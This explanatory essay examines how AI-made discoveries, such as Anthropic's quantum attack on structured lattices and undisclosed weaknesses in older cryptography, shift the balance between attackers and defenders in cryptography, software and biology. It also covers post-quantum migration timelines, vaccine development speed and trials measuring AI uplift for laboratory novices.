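The lattices in these standards have extra algebraic patterns that make encryption faster. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks ignore these patterns. Cryptographers could therefore hope that the patterns did not help attackers.

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal version of Claude had found. One gives a quantum algorithm that uses the patterns. The other three support the security of lattice systems, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The proofs are machine-checked in Lean.

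Anthropic had shared the work two weeks earlier with several members of a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the attack's running time as quasi-polynomial, which means that as the lattice's structured components grow, the attacker's work increases much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. A quasi-polynomial attack can still take an enormous number of steps at the sizes people use, so the attack may not break the standards. The next table compares two hypothetical attacks on a lattice whose components have size *n*. The older one takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and the newer one takes *n*^(20 log₂ *n*).

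| Size (*n*) | Older attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³⁹²⁰ |

The newer attack has a large advantage on huge lattices but is useless at size 256, which both ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. These standards reach higher security levels by adding more components of the same size, so the attack's advantage doesn't directly apply to them. CIRG estimates that breaking even their weakest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

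The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the result more starkly in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson 2026), written hours before the papers came out. He concluded that the structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, so some of the main "post-quantum" systems don't deserve the name. He also expected the method to be impractical. The disagreement is mostly about what "hard" means. A theorist wants a problem whose difficulty grows quickly with size, while a bank wants nobody to read its messages for thirty years. The bank should still take some notice, because CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and can't tell whether they will make the standards easier to break. CIRG also mentions a separate, slightly faster non-quantum attack on structured lattices, which came from OpenAI's October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about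 how hard certain logic problems are. AI therefore weakened the theoretical support for structured lattices twice in about five weeks.

Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or otherwise, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence of their security. A failed search by one model is not conclusive, since AISLE found flaws in curl after other tools had found none. But cryptographers have always had to rely on failed attacks for their confidence, and AI can supply many more of them. Failed attacks help others only if they are published, so CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

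The result was hard to keep private for two weeks. Rumors spread that RSA had been broken. Charles Hoskinson, whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title, a short fingerprint meant to prove he knew the title without revealing it. According to Aaronson, Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash.

### Discoveries that remain secret

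Two days after Anthropic's papers came out, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affect some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

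Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that these discoveries are unrelated to the lattice papers. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, the agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer. He expected only states to be able to use the discovery.

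On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used systems while testing unreleased models. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They don't say whether both found the same weakness. If they did, that would be a collision, and a third laboratory with a similar model might find the weakness too. Even if the weaknesses differ, two successes within months suggest that others could follow.

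*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses about which systems are affected. Several point to 256-bit elliptic curves, but no government or company has confirmed this. The NSA's guidance is poor evidence because it lists methods to remove without calling any of them broken. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet.

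NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organizations to accelerate their planned move to those standards, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Soghoian points out that this confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work. The later joint statement fills part of this gap, since the two companies say the secret weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

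Secrecy makes more sense for a weakness in old cryptography than for an ordinary software flaw. Publishing a software flaw can push a slow maintainer to write a patch, but the replacement for the old cryptography already exists, and the remaining work is to install it. Publishing details of the weakness would help attackers immediately and speed up installation only by persuading people that the threat is real. But an administrator who doesn't know which algorithm is weak has to treat all the old ones as urgent.

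The US government may go beyond secrecy and restrict the research itself. Soghoian recounts a December 6 Reuters report that the NSA had halted the AI companies' cryptography research and proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a first look at findings. Such rules bind only the laboratories that would have reported their discoveries anyway. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the two companies cite, argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. A short halt could still be worthwhile if it keeps details from leaking while the most exposed systems switch, but a long one would deprive defenders of the warnings and failed attacks they need.

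### Why replacement takes years

A browser can't use a new encryption method until the website at the other end supports it too. Each organization has to find every place where it uses the old method, including products whose suppliers chose it. Some devices have the old method built into a chip. The NSA warned that organizations that buy equipment without post-quantum protection now could have to replace hardware later.

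The new methods also use larger keys and signatures. With a common elliptic-curve method, each side sends 32 bytes to agree on a key, while the middle version of ML-KEM needs a public key of 1,184 bytes. A signature grows from 64 bytes to 2,420 in the smallest version of ML-DSA. The increase makes little difference to a website, but a bank card or an industrial sensor that reserves 100 bytes for a signature may need a new design.

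Government deadlines allow years for the move to post-quantum cryptography. Under an executive order signed in June 2026, US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2030 for agreeing on keys and by 2031 for signatures, and finish everything by 2035. Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said these dates "aren't optional".

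Part of the switch has happened quickly. Martin reports that about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network now uses ML-KEM, because a few browser makers and hosting companies could turn it on for everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. If they meet that date, much of the usual timetable must be due to low priority rather than technical limits, at least for companies with plenty of engineers. Shared automation can help others find old encryption in their programs and rewrite the code, but people still have to visit the sensors in person.

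Moving quickly also has risks. Ryan advises people who already use the new standards to change nothing yet, because a mistake during a hurried change is more likely to expose data than the new lattice attack is. Soghoian fears an upgrade like the one for the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the new algorithms are relatively young. In 2022, two researchers broke another young algorithm, the NIST competition candidate SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core.

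A hybrid deals with much of this problem by combining an old method and a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. If each had an independent 5% chance of failing within ten years, the chance of both failing would be one in 400. The two methods have to rely on different mathematics, because a single discovery could break two similar ones together. CIRG recommends hybrids, the highest security level that each application can support, and systems designed so that owners can replace one method quickly. It also recommends that NIST standardize more alternatives, even less efficient ones. ML-KEM, a lattice method, usually runs in a hybrid already, so an attack that broke either it or its older partner would leave the other in place.

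### Messages recorded today

A software patch protects a system from the day somebody installs it, but new encryption doesn't protect messages an attacker has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced this problem to a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to switch to new encryption, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old encryption. Some data will become readable too soon if

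*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a clinic's records must stay private for 25 years, the clinic needs five years to switch to new encryption, and an attack on the old encryption arrives in 12 years. The clinic has a problem because the privacy period and the switching time add up to 30 years, which is more than 12. Anyone who copies the records it sends today will be able to read them for the last 13 years in which they must stay private. Switching in one year instead of five would expose about a fifth as many records, but it wouldn't protect those already copied. A shop that also needs five years to switch, but whose payment data loses its value after three, has a total of eight years, so its switch is less urgent.

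AI may reduce *y* by speeding up the switch, and it may reduce *z* without warning through a mathematical discovery. Most planning used to treat *z* as the time until somebody builds a large quantum computer, which engineers could at least try to forecast, but nobody has a good way to forecast a mathematical discovery.

Replacing signature methods is less urgent because an old signature contains no secret to read later. An attacker has to forge one while somebody still accepts it. The exception is long-lived equipment. A car that will check its software updates with an old signature method in 2040 needs a replacement method before it leaves the factory, unless the maker can update the part that checks signatures.

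The balance in cryptography therefore depends on who makes the discovery first. Defenders benefit if it is a laboratory that reports its findings and the switch finishes before anyone else makes the same discovery. If it is an attacker, they can secretly read recorded messages, possibly for years, and no later repair can undo that.

### What each side needs in biology

A biological attack takes more than a mathematical discovery. An attacker needs materials, a place to work and skills that people usually learn by practice, and a mistake can infect the attacker or attract attention. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and university-trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s caused no known injuries. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a government laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Two cases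 are limited evidence, but they fit the view that skill and access used to matter more than information.

Defenders have a longer list of tasks. They have to notice an outbreak, identify the cause, design a vaccine or drug, test it on people, manufacture it and get it to everyone at risk. Unlike a patch, a vaccine can't be copied for free, and each dose protects mainly the person who receives it.

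The two sides also start at different times. An attacker can take two years to prepare, but the defender's work on a vaccine may begin only when patients fall ill. Slow preparation isn't much help to a defender who doesn't know about the attack. It helps mainly by discouraging some attackers and by giving suppliers, colleagues and the police more chances to notice.

Detecting an outbreak early can help more than developing a vaccine faster. If an outbreak doubles every five days, finding it 20 days sooner means finding it at one sixteenth the size. AI can help laboratories spot an unfamiliar genetic sequence in sewage or patient samples, but only if someone collects the samples.

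### The 342 days of one COVID-19 vaccine

Moderna developed its COVID-19 vaccine with the US National Institutes of Health faster than almost any vaccine before it.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Scientists in China publish the virus's genetic sequence | |
| January 13 | Moderna and its partners settle on a design | 2 |
| February 7 | Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials | 25 |
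| February 24 | Moderna ships the batch after quality tests | 17 |
| March 16 | The first volunteer receives a dose | 21 |
| July 27 | The final trial begins | 133 |
| November 16 | Moderna announces that the vaccine works | 112 |
| December 18 | The US regulator authorizes emergency use | 32 |

Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days to authorization. A model that designed it instantly would have shortened the total by less than 1%. Human trials, from the first dose to the first evidence that the vaccine worked, took 245 days, or 72% of the total.

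Much of that time depended on human bodies and the spread of the virus. Volunteers in the final trial received two doses 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose. However quickly the researchers worked, no volunteer's illness could count until 42 days after the first dose. The researchers then had to wait for enough volunteers to fall ill. The first analysis included 95 cases among 30,000 volunteers, and 90 of those cases were in the placebo group. If the virus had spread half as fast, the researchers would have waited much longer for the same evidence.

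Faster research could still shorten the 42 days of making and checking the first batch by predicting which production settings will work. It could also identify blood measurements that predict protection, so that regulators don't always have to wait for people to fall ill. US regulators did something similar in 2022. They asked for boosters matched to new variants on June 30 and authorized them 62 days later, on August 31, relying on earlier human data and animal tests. They could move that quickly because the original vaccine had already gone through large trials and reached many millions of people.

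The two-day design also depended on years of earlier work. Researchers already knew how to stabilize the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, and Moderna had a way to turn a genetic sequence into a vaccine. AI may therefore help defenders most before an outbreak, by preparing and partly testing vaccine designs for many families of viruses, which requires funding before anyone is ill.

Governments removed some delays without any new research by paying for factories and doses before the trial results were in, accepting that they might have to throw the doses away. But distribution remained slow and unequal. By the end of 2021, more than half the world's people had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

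### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

Biological knowledge has become easier to get. Bengio and colleagues reported in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also cited a test in which one model did better than 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. But they found it hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still holds attackers back, and the offense-defense balance in biology depends heavily on that.

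Written tests and laboratory work have produced different results. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who had Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. A written plan can omit problems that would arise in the laboratory.

The research organization Active Site tested bench work directly in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while attempting harmless laboratory tasks that represent steps in working with viruses. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. This is a difference of about four people versus five, which is too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and its success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's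 in a combined estimate, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It doesn't rule out a moderate effect, which could compound over several steps. If a project has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, the chance of finishing is about 3%. Raising each chance to 60% raises the total to almost 8%. The trial is also weak evidence about December 2026 models, which are much stronger, and about people who already have training. A trained person with a laboratory needs less help, so AI might be able to supply what is missing.

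### The case for the defenders

Attackers can't download laboratory skill or equipment, so faster research leaves much of their work as slow as before. If reading and planning take four months of a two-year project, even a perfect AI adviser leaves 20 months of practical work. Defenders can also add obstacles at steps that many attackers must go through. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check their customers and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that screening software had missed some AI-designed proteins, and the software's makers released an improved version before the details became public. That repair worked much like a software patch, but it protects only against orders placed with companies that screen.

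Some defenses work without anyone identifying the pathogen first. Good air filters and well-fitting masks remove particles whether the virus on them is old, new or artificial. A change in the virus that defeats a vaccine usually makes no difference to a filter. If each infected person would infect three others on average, and filters and masks each halve transmission with effects that multiply, the average falls to 0.75 and the outbreak shrinks. The browser protections similarly stopped many exploits without a patch for the particular flaw.

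Filters don't stop diseases that spread through food or insects, people tire of masks, and fitting ventilation to schools and hospitals takes years. But defenders can do that work before an attack. Faster research then helps an attacker little, because defenders don't have to design something new in response.

So far, the published laboratory evidence doesn't show AI giving novices a decisive advantage. Defenders in biology are still worse off than in software, because one successful attack could spread far beyond its first victims while a vaccine is still in trials. An equal speed-up in research probably helps the attacker more unless defenders already have stored protective equipment, early detection and factories ready to produce vaccines. Defenders who have these could gain from the speed-up because they could put a good design to use.

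### Three fields side by side

| | Software | Cryptography | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of attack** | Often low. One exploit can work on thousands of systems. | Far beyond anyone's means, until somebody finds a shortcut. It can then fall suddenly. | High in materials, skill and personal risk. AI lowers the cost of knowledge most. |
| **Cost of checking a defense** | Low for a test of one attack. Higher to confirm that a patch breaks nothing. | Low for a proof. Confidence that a problem is hard takes years of failed attacks. | High. Vaccines need human trials, though a filter is cheap to test. |
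| **Time to deploy it** | Hours with automatic updates. Months or longer at slow institutions. | Months for browsers and large services. Years for hardware and old systems. | Months for a vaccine made from a prepared design. Years for a new kind of vaccine or better ventilation. |
| **Does one fix protect everyone?** | Everyone who installs the patch. | Everyone who switches, but not messages already recorded. | No. People need their own doses, and buildings their own filters, though each also protects others to some extent. |
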